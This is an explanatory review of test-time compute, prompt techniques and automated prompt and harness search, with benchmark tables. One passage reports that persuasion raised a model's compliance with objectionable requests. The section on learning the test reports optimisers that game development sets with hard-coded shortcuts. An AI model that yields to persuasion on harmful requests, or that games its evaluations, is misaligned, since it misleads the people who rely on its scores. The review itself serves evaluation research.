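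- HealthBench supplied 100 difficult medical conversations, which a model marked against doctors' checklists.

The researchers added earlier AISI data from two cyber benchmarks. The first, with data on ten models, has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The second, The Last Ones, with data on five models, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

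Each run had a budget of 5 to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the harness summarised older text when the context window filled up. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. With oracle feedback, the harness also reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A run ended early if a judging model rated three or more successive answers as equivalent. There were five runs per task in each condition. The cyber runs all had oracle feedback.

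The table gives average gains in percentage points. The middle columns compare the largest budget in common use with the tested one. The last two columns compare the first submission with the highest score across all submissions. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they cannot be added.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget, in tokens | Larger budget, no feedback | Larger budget, oracle | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, oracle |
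|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1M, 10M | 11.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HLE | 64,000, 5M | 8.3 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10M | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

TerminalBench's small gain from a larger budget is misleading because the budget rose only from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below FrontierMath's 12. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% at 10 million on the two software benchmarks.

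McFadyen and colleagues considered a curve flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached the limit. By that measure, every model was still improving on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while newer ones generally kept improving. On HLE without feedback, five of the six models flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

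### How the study counted success

A run counted as successful if any submission was right, even when the model had no feedback and went on to submit something else. This resembles pass@k, because each submission is another attempt. A model that submitted four different answers to an HLE question got full credit if only the third was correct, though a user would not have known which to believe. The no-feedback gains in the table are therefore higher than a user would get by reading only the final answer.

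The researchers also scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a right answer kept it. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

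Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. Models have no tools on HLE, so they often cannot detect a wrong answer, and feedback prompts them to try another. On TerminalBench, the model already had the results of its commands. Feedback there mostly reduced the number of submissions needed, with 90% of the gain arriving by the fifth instead of the fourteenth.

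McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. With ten runs, the solve rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. The budget was only an upper limit, though. Without feedback, 98% of HLE runs ended because the model was repeating itself, so a single run left tokens unused that ten fresh runs could use.

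Marking errors probably inflated the HealthBench figure too. The pass mark was 0.38, and the marking model's scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the errors were normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The true effect is smaller than in this example because errors on the same question tended to go in the same direction. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but that is true of an average, and pass@10 needs only one score above the mark. On HLE, the marking model accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so that gain is not due to marking errors.

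### What newer models did with more tokens

Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that the researchers analysed task by task, and the additional tasks were often harder. They also succeeded more consistently on tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks, so most of the progress came from solving more tasks rather than from using fewer tokens on each.

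The benefit of starting again in separate runs was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence on its own because it covers only 12 problems and six models.

Tests with small token budgets can understate how well models perform on cyber tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI worked with the security company Irregular to run models on private tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

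The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours when the models had 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks when they had 50 million. If a model's score is still rising with the token budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

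### When to revise, resample or stop

Revision makes the most sense when a restart would discard a lot of useful work. In the AISI study, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget reached about 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, 9 million on FrontierMath and 5 million on TerminalBench. Below those levels, each short run had too few tokens to make meaningful progress. Revision also needs a check that provides new information, such as a failed test.

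Resampling suits short problems. Ten runs overtook a single run at about 219,000 tokens on HLE and 23,000 on HealthBench. If the answers are short and easy to compare, voting is the natural first choice and the baseline any critique loop should beat. If a reliable test can identify a success, writing a few different drafts and repairing each once is a better use of a small budget than repairing one draft many times.

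Longer runs can make answers worse, but McFadyen and colleagues' curves of success against tokens do not show this. The curves cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit once it has submitted a right answer. The decline appears when only the last answer counts, as on HealthBench.

A long run can also waste money without making the answer worse. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success fell as the budget grew, because more runs succeeded, and then rose as the extra tokens went to runs that had already made a fatal mistake. Past that point, it is cheaper to abandon a run and start a new one.

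## How a hand-written prompt raises a score

Voting, revision and longer runs all use more computation on each question. Rewording the prompt can add almost none, although some of the best-known wordings work by making the model write more. A hand-written prompt may contain a description of the task and the answer format, worked examples, a request for step-by-step working, relevant facts, and a role, threat or reward. Some of these parts help much less than they used to.

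### The task and the answer format

A model may fail to do something because the prompt lacks the instruction to do it. For example, when Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to include all the given concepts, its first answers covered far more of them.

Instructions about format help the marking program find the answer, and a bad one can lower a score sharply. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and ended each prompt with a phrase leading into the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the model scored 12.7% with a phrase adapted to the answer format and 54.3% with the plain words "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure cannot reflect what the model knew, and most of its replies probably contained no answer that the program could read. On a test about dates, the adapted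 phrase did better, 49.3% against 33.6%.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured how a format instruction affects reliability. They asked two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond 100 times. Their standard prompt included an instruction to begin the reply with "The correct answer is". When they removed it, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly at least 51 times hardly changed.

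The models may have reasoned less consistently without the instruction, or the marking program may occasionally have missed a right answer in a freely worded reply. Even rare misses would matter at the strict standard. If the program randomly missed 1% of right answers, a question the model always answered correctly would have only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 times, but it would still easily pass by majority.

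### Worked examples

Researchers call a prompt with worked examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot". Examples might seem to teach the model how to do the task, but consider this prompt, in which both labels are wrong:

```
Review: The soup was cold.           Label: positive
Review: We will certainly go back.   Label: negative
Review: The waiter was charming.     Label:
```

The prompt still shows that the inputs are short restaurant reviews, that the possible labels are "positive" and "negative", and that one word should follow each review. A model that learned to recognize praise during training may need no other information to label the reviews.

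In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, using two ways of computing each answer. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, but tested the largest models on only six sets. With 16 examples in the prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

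Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. In most of the setups, swapping the example inputs for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Performance hardly improved beyond eight examples. That makes sense if the examples mainly show the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect, since a handful is enough for that.

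The labels did matter in some cases. GPT-J, an open model, lost nearly 10% in classification when every label was wrong. Min and colleagues also used familiar tasks, such as judging sentiment, which the models could already partly do. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, only the example pairs show the rule, so scrambling the outputs would make the puzzle unsolvable. A company that sorts its invoices by codes it invented would likewise need correct examples. The models in the experiment all date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to wrong labels.

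### Working before the answer

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers immediately, it has to complete all the reasoning before the first token of the answer. Writing out a step first makes that step part of the input for everything that follows, so the model can carry out a longer series of computations, each using the result of the one before.

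Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by adding the solution steps to the examples in the prompt. One prompt begins with a solved example about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3 balls each, followed by a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

| Prompt | Answer shown in the tennis example | Model's answer about the apples |
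|---|---|---|
| Without working | 11 | 27 |
| With working | 2 cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 |

When the model came to the last addition in the second version, the 3 was already in its input, and it only had to add 6.

With eight examples of this kind, PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, scored 56.9% on GSM8K, up from 17.9%. A version of GPT-3 that its developers had fine-tuned for such problems and paired with a separate verifier had scored 55%.

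Wei and colleagues then tested which feature of the working mattered. One variant had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and another had it give its answer before its reasoning. Neither did noticeably better than a prompt without working, so extra tokens alone were not enough for these models, and the reasoning had to come before the answer. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, where the hard part is often turning the story into an equation.

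The method helped only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than without the method. Problems that needed a single step gained little or nothing. The gain could also depend on who wrote the examples. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people may have flipped it. It scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50.0% without written reasoning. Two of the researchers failed to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly.

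Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were not essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, had the model write its working, and then ran the model again on both to get the final answer. The score of text-davinci-002 on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples without working raised it only to 15.6%, and eight with working raised it to 48.7%, so most of the benefit came from the working. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the added sentence raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7%.

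Kojima and colleagues used two phrases to obtain the final answer, which makes it possible to tell whether a higher score comes from better reasoning or a repaired format. Each cell gives the score without the step-by-step sentence, then with it.

| Test | Phrase adapted to the format | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| Coin flips | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
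| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |

The mathematics gain is nearly the same in both columns, which suggests that it came from the step-by-step working. On coin flips, the 79-point gain shrinks to 34 with the other phrase. On StrategyQA the gain disappears, so the step-by-step sentence probably did little there except produce answers that the program could read. On CommonsenseQA, where the model needed knowledge more than reasoning, the sentence lowered the score with either phrase.

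### Politeness, threats and roles

Much popular advice about prompts concerns tone. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", again with 100 runs per question. They tested two models at three pass standards each and found a significant difference in one of the six comparisons. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" when the standard was a correct answer in a majority of runs.

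Individual questions varied far more. On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other wording. Differences that large over 100 runs are unlikely to be due to chance, although the runs used temperature 0 and may not have been fully independent. The differences largely cancelled out over the whole test, so a user who gets a better answer to one question by being polite can infer almost nothing about whether politeness will help with the next.

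The same group at the University of Pennsylvania later tested other popular tricks, including threatening a model and offering it a tip. Neither significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Results on individual questions again changed sharply, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

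Telling the model that it is an expert, such as a world-class physicist, did not reliably make its answers more accurate either. An expert role from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and the role of a layperson or a toddler often did. This is probably because a role changes which kind of writer the model imitates without adding to what it knows. An expert role can't improve a model that already answers as well as it can, but the role of someone who knows less can still make its answers worse.

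Tone can matter when a model fails a task because it refuses to do it. In another of the group's experiments, persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. A safety test that counts refusals as failures could therefore give a much lower score than a persuasive user would get, even though persuasion doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

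### Medprompt, part by part

Medprompt combined several of these methods and became a well-known example of what prompting could do for a general model. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, built it at Microsoft for GPT-4 and tested it on medical examination questions. It needs a stock of training questions with known answers, which it prepares once:

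1. GPT-4 writes step-by-step working and an answer for each training question.
2. The program discards every question that GPT-4 got wrong, on the assumption that its reasoning is unreliable there.
3. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processes the remaining questions.

For each new question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning for each. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program returns the most common answer. Shuffling the options reduces the effect of any bias toward a particular position, such as the first.

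On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned on medical material, had scored 86.5% with a procedure that could call the model 44 times per question.

Nori and colleagues added the components one after another and measured each gain. Step-by-step working added 3.4 points, examples 2.2, and voting over shuffled options another 2.2. The components overlap, so adding them in a different order would have changed the gain measured for each, and the researchers present the figures only as approximations. Voting is extra computation that any method could use, and writing out the working also uses more tokens.

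With five fixed examples in the prompt and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% when they used reasoning written by medical experts. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, which may be why they helped more, though Nori and colleagues did not test that separately.

The researchers set aside a fifth of each of their nine benchmarks until they had finished the prompt, to check that they had not fitted it to particular test questions. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the questions set aside and 90.6% on the rest, so there is no sign that the prompt depended on questions they had seen. On eight sets outside medicine, including law, accounting and nursing, it scored an average of 7.3 points more than a plain prompt, about the same as its gain in medicine. Setting questions aside cannot rule out that GPT-4 was trained on some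 of the public ones.

### The same parts on a reasoning model

A year later, a newer model had removed much of Medprompt's advantage. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. With a plain prompt and no examples, the model scored 96.0% on MedQA, nearly six points above GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. On 275 questions from a Japanese licensing examination, it scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The examination was held after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its lead.

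The researchers then tested Medprompt's components separately on o1-preview. Including five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples slightly lowered scores on average across all the benchmarks. A more detailed task description helped a little. Shuffling the answer options and voting over the results helped on every benchmark.

The prompt's wording could still influence how much inference compute o1-preview used for reasoning. The model used many more reasoning tokens when told to take all the time it needed than when told that the user was in an emergency and needed a quick answer. Accuracy generally rose with the number of reasoning tokens.

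Explicitly asking for step-by-step working no longer helps reasoning models much. Wharton Generative AI Labs found that it gave them only marginal gains and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Models without reasoning training still improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable, so the request could make them fail some questions they had previously got right.

Training is the most plausible reason for the change. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 work through a problem before answering, and its documentation advises against prompting the model to do so. The request that became nearly redundant was for this same working, which supports the explanation. The comparison between GPT-4 and o1-preview cannot prove it, because the two models also differ in other ways.

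The older methods still helped in some cases. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt and about 92% with Medprompt. Running the whole test with Medprompt cost about $50, while o1-preview with a five-way vote reached about 96% for about $500. On one benchmark of clinical knowledge, GPT-4 with Medprompt beat o1-preview with a plain prompt, by 95.8% to 93.6%. MedQA has little room left to measure progress, because some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answers and o1-preview may already have been close to the highest possible score.

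### Information the model does not have

Relevant facts are the hardest part of a prompt to replace with better reasoning. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back a pair of boots after 40 days. A model that has never seen the shop's policy can only guess, however long it reasons. With the policy in the prompt, even a weak model can probably answer. In a 2024 study, Nori and colleagues make the same argument for medicine, where knowledge changes faster than developers retrain their models.

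In two of the experiments on revision, models improved their answers with the help of outside information. Search results produced nearly all of ChatGPT's gain on HotpotQA in tests by Gou and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.1, a far more capable model, revised its answers almost perfectly once Lee and colleagues told it which checklist items it had failed.

A newer model may know more public facts, so a prompt that recites textbook medicine will probably stop helping. But no model can know the contents of private documents, events after its training ended or the user's preferences unless it is told. A task description therefore remains useful when the user wants something unusual, such as dates in a particular format, and examples remain useful when they define a rule the model could not have learned.

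Adding text to a prompt can also lower the score. According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI warns in its advice for o1 that too much retrieved material can make answers worse. Parts of a prompt that helped an older model can also hurt a newer one's performance, as the five examples did with o1-preview. It therefore makes sense to retest a prompt on a reasoning model without the examples and the request for step-by-step working, and to restore them only if the score falls.

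## How programs search for better prompts

Someone who writes a prompt by hand tries a wording, reads some answers and tries again. A program can run the same process over many more wordings. It needs a set of development examples, a way to score each answer, a way to propose new prompts and a rule for deciding which ones to keep. If π is a prompt, x₁ to xₙ are the development examples and μ is the score of an answer, from 0 to 1, the program looks for the prompt with the highest average score:

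J(π) = (1/n) × [μ(answer to x₁ with π) + … + μ(answer to xₙ with π)]

Prompt search leaves the model's weights fixed, but like training, it usually needs examples with known answers. It is a form of learning that stores its results as text. The best prompt's score is partly due to luck, so a fair test uses questions that the search did not use.

### Early prompt optimisers

In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, a model reads a few inputs with their correct outputs and writes instructions that fit them. The program scores each instruction and keeps the best. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, notes that APE also had an optional multi-round search, which was off by default and stopped helping after a few rounds. In OPRO, from 2023, the model also sees the scores of earlier prompts before it proposes a new one, as *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) explains.

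DSPy, also from 2023, extended the idea to systems that call a model several times. A developer specifies what each call receives and returns, and an optimiser writes the prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such optimiser, MIPROv2. In the paper's experiments, MIPROv2 generated 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of worked examples, then used a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which combinations to try next.

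### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a model read the records of earlier runs, explain the failures in words and rewrite a prompt accordingly. A run here means one attempt by the whole system at one example, including the scoring. The procedure is as follows:

```
pool = [system with its starting prompts]
score it on every validation example
repeat until the budget of runs is used up:
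    parent = choose a candidate from the pool
    component = the next model call in turn
    run parent on 3 training examples
    collect the traces, scores and written feedback
    new_prompt = model(component's prompt + traces + scores + feedback)
    child = parent with new_prompt in that component
    run child on the same 3 examples
    if child scores higher than parent:
        score child on every validation example
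        add child to pool
return the candidate with the best average validation score
```

A trace contains what the model received and wrote at each step. The scoring program provides the written feedback, which can often include more detail than a number. For questions that require searching for documents, for example, it lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found.

One of the systems answers HotpotQA questions by searching, summarising what it finds and searching again. The starting prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and the summary. The prompt that GEPA found for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, told it to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the question was about a whole region's population and the first document covered one parish, the new query should name the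 region. The same advice applies to many other questions.

To choose which candidate to revise, GEPA looks at individual validation examples as well as averages. Suppose that three prompts have these scores:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The program skips C because A does at least as well on every example and better on one. Of the two that remain, A is best on three examples and B on one, so the program picks A with probability 3/4 and B with 1/4. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never return to B and would lose whatever instruction solved example 4. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

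### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA with Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks. Besides HotpotQA and AIME 2025, they used IFBench (following precise instructions about output), HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing personal details) and LiveBench-Math. With Qwen3 8B, they also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark. The table gives scores on test questions that neither method had used.

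| Test | Qwen3 8B, start | After GRPO | After GEPA | Runs used by GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, start → GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
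| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 58.2 → 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 | 53.0 → 65.2 |

The largest gains are far too big to be due to chance. On HotpotQA, for example, Qwen3 8B answered 60 more of the 300 test questions correctly. Its gain on IFBench, one of the smallest, was five questions out of 294, which could be due to chance. AIME has only 30 problems, so GRPO's lead there amounts to fewer than two problems, although the researchers ran each problem five times.

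GEPA needed far fewer runs than GRPO, but the paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer is generous. That figure matches the result on IFBench if we count only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its final prompt. The full search took 3,593 runs, and a user would not have known that it could stop earlier. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidate prompts on the validation examples. Only 79 to 737 runs supplied traces for the model to learn from before GEPA found its best prompt. All the GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini together cost $86.

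The comparison is less informative about how well each method would eventually perform. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent reinforcement learning projects use up to hundreds of thousands of runs, so GRPO might have kept improving with more. In the main tests, GRPO also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but the gap was similar in a separate test that trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer.

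### What a written diagnosis adds

A HotpotQA run that gives a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model wrote a poor search query, misread a document or answered in the wrong format. Identifying the cause with reinforcement learning requires comparing many runs with different scores. A model that reads the trace may immediately detect, for example, that the second query repeated the first, and can write a rule against repeating queries.

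GEPA's diagnoses resemble the lessons in Reflexion, but Reflexion used those lessons to retry the same task. GEPA keeps a rewritten prompt only if it scores higher on a small batch of examples, and it chooses the final prompt by its average score over the whole validation set. A user can then apply that prompt to new questions without further criticism. The search takes a lot of computation but runs only once, while a critique-and-revise loop adds computation to every question.

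The diagnosis may not cause most of the improvement. Chen replaced GEPA's reflection with APE's simple recipe of writing prompts from random examples and keeping the best ones. On GPT-4.1 Mini, both methods averaged about 61% over the same six benchmarks, but the simple method used 1,761 runs per benchmark, compared with GEPA's 3,936. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and also did better on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method did better on IFBench and PUPA.

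Chen ran only one search per method, and gave the simple method a much larger budget on HoVer after a small one did poorly. The results still suggest that GEPA's diagnoses matter most when a task has several steps that can fail. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) likewise compared three search strategies, the most elaborate of which wrote code to diagnose errors. None was best on all three benchmarks.

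### Searching over the harness

Prompt optimisers change only the prompts in a harness, whereas *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also searches over the harness's code. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, receives a folder with the code, scores and full traces of every harness tried so far. The agent chooses what to read and writes new harnesses. Meta-Harness then tests them and adds the results to the folder.

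On the coding benchmark TerminalBench-2, the agent's first two harnesses lowered the score from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. Their code repairs differed, but both had a new prompt that told the model to clean up its files, a common factor the agent could not have found from the scores alone. The agent concluded that the model was deleting files it still needed. When the agent restored the old prompt and kept only the first harness's repairs, the score recovered to 63.3%.

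Lee and colleagues also measured how much this information helped on a text classification task. When the agent saw only code and scores, its best harness reached 41.3% on the examples used for the search. Adding model-written summaries lowered that to 38.7%, while giving the agent the full traces raised it to 56.7%. Summaries can apparently leave out details that the agent needs for its next revision.

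The classification results held up on new questions. The search tested 40 harnesses using gpt-oss 120B on three tasks: predicting criminal charges, diseases and the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The selected harness scored 48.6% on held-out questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Most of the gain came from legal cases, where the score rose from 29% to 45%, while the chemistry score fell by 2 points. On nine other classification datasets not used in the search, the selected harness averaged 73.1% and the hand-designed one 70.2%.

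In mathematics, the search produced 109 harnesses that look up similar solved problems before the model answers. The selected harness raised the average score of five models on 200 new problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. An ordinary keyword lookup over the same solved problems gave 37.5%, so most of the gain did not require the search.

A search took a few hours and typically tested about 60 harnesses. Testing accounts for most of the cost, and a single test could generate up to 10 million tokens of records. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) chooses informative tasks for each round instead of testing every harness on all of them. This cut the cost of a harness search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 67% to 80% and produced similar results.

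### Learning the test instead of the task

A search can also raise its score by exploiting quirks of the development examples. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined 25 searches by Meta-Harness and two other systems, of which 21 had significantly raised the score on the examples used for searching. They split each gain into three parts:

gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

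The researchers estimated overfitting by disabling the shortcuts they could find in the new harness and measuring how far the score fell. They estimated the effect of extra computation by giving the original harness as much inference compute as the new one. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

In the most extreme case, Meta-Harness expanded the harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the household game from the Reflexion experiments, from 66 to 503 lines of code. The new harness solved every task in the search set without calling the model, using fixed rules such as a list of where each object usually is.

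The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, because Ding and colleagues may have missed some shortcuts. Five of the 25 new harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks, including two in which they had found neither overfitting nor extra computation. The percentages measure gains on the search examples, so they do not contradict Lee and colleagues' held-out results on other tasks.

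Prompts can overfit too. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for Terminal-Bench 2.0 grew from 5 lines to 195 and included lessons named after individual tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. GEPA encourages this by instructing the model to record all the niche facts it can find about the task. Such facts help only if they recur in later questions.

A larger development set makes overfitting harder. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu and Tang in which systems kept any change that raised the score. With 16 development examples, the final score on those examples was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions, and the gap was far smaller with 256.

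Even testing on 100 examples may not reveal that a change is harmful. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a page of advice for the model. SkillOpt accepted one edit that raised the HotpotQA score by 0.8 points on 100 examples, but the score on 500 new questions was 6.2 points below the baseline. The edit told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers, and the scoring rule penalised the extra words.

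### Better starting prompts and independent tests

GEPA's large gains began from very plain prompts, which left room for obvious improvements. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) started it from a hand-engineered prompt, and the two reported scores rose by only 1.5 and 2.8 points, while the prompt became four and a half times as long. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA used about 8,000 evaluations without improving on the original prompt. The task was to make Qwen3 8B endorse a user's actions in the same cases as a human adviser had, and the feedback may have contained little the optimiser could use.

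Giummarra and colleagues also ran GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. An early trial with a carefully written starting prompt produced no improvement, so they started from one-line prompts instead in the main experiment. The table gives scores on new questions. The HotpotQA score gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the MATH-500 score is the percentage of correct answers.

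| Model and test | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |

In Giummarra and colleagues' test, GEPA produced no gain on HotpotQA, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt. The prompt already contained the relevant documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, so the models never had to write a search query. Agrawal and colleagues' 20- and 31-point gains came from a different test, so this result does not refute them, but it suggests that they came largely from learning how to search.

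The mathematics gains were statistically significant for both models. For DeepSeek, however, the researchers attribute most of the gain to the form of the answers. The new prompt told the model to write only the final answer in a marked box, to give exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice letters in the form the scoring program expected. Format explains less of Qwen's gain, which was largest in intermediate algebra, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 92.3% on 52 problems. Qwen wrote fewer tokens with GEPA's prompt, but the prompt itself was so much longer that the total token count per answer rose by 63%.

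Some of the improvement also disappears when a model gets many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) repeated a harness search three times on each of three benchmarks. The gain was largest when the model had one attempt and shrank when it had 64 or 128 and needed only one to succeed. Much of the gain came from the model succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

### Using a prompt with another model

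An optimised prompt combines knowledge about the task with corrections for one model's tendencies, and only the task knowledge is likely to help a different model. Agrawal and colleagues ran the whole search with Qwen3 8B, then used the resulting prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The HotpotQA prompts, which included advice on searching, kept most of their benefit and added 27.7 points. The LiveBench-Math prompt added only 1.1.

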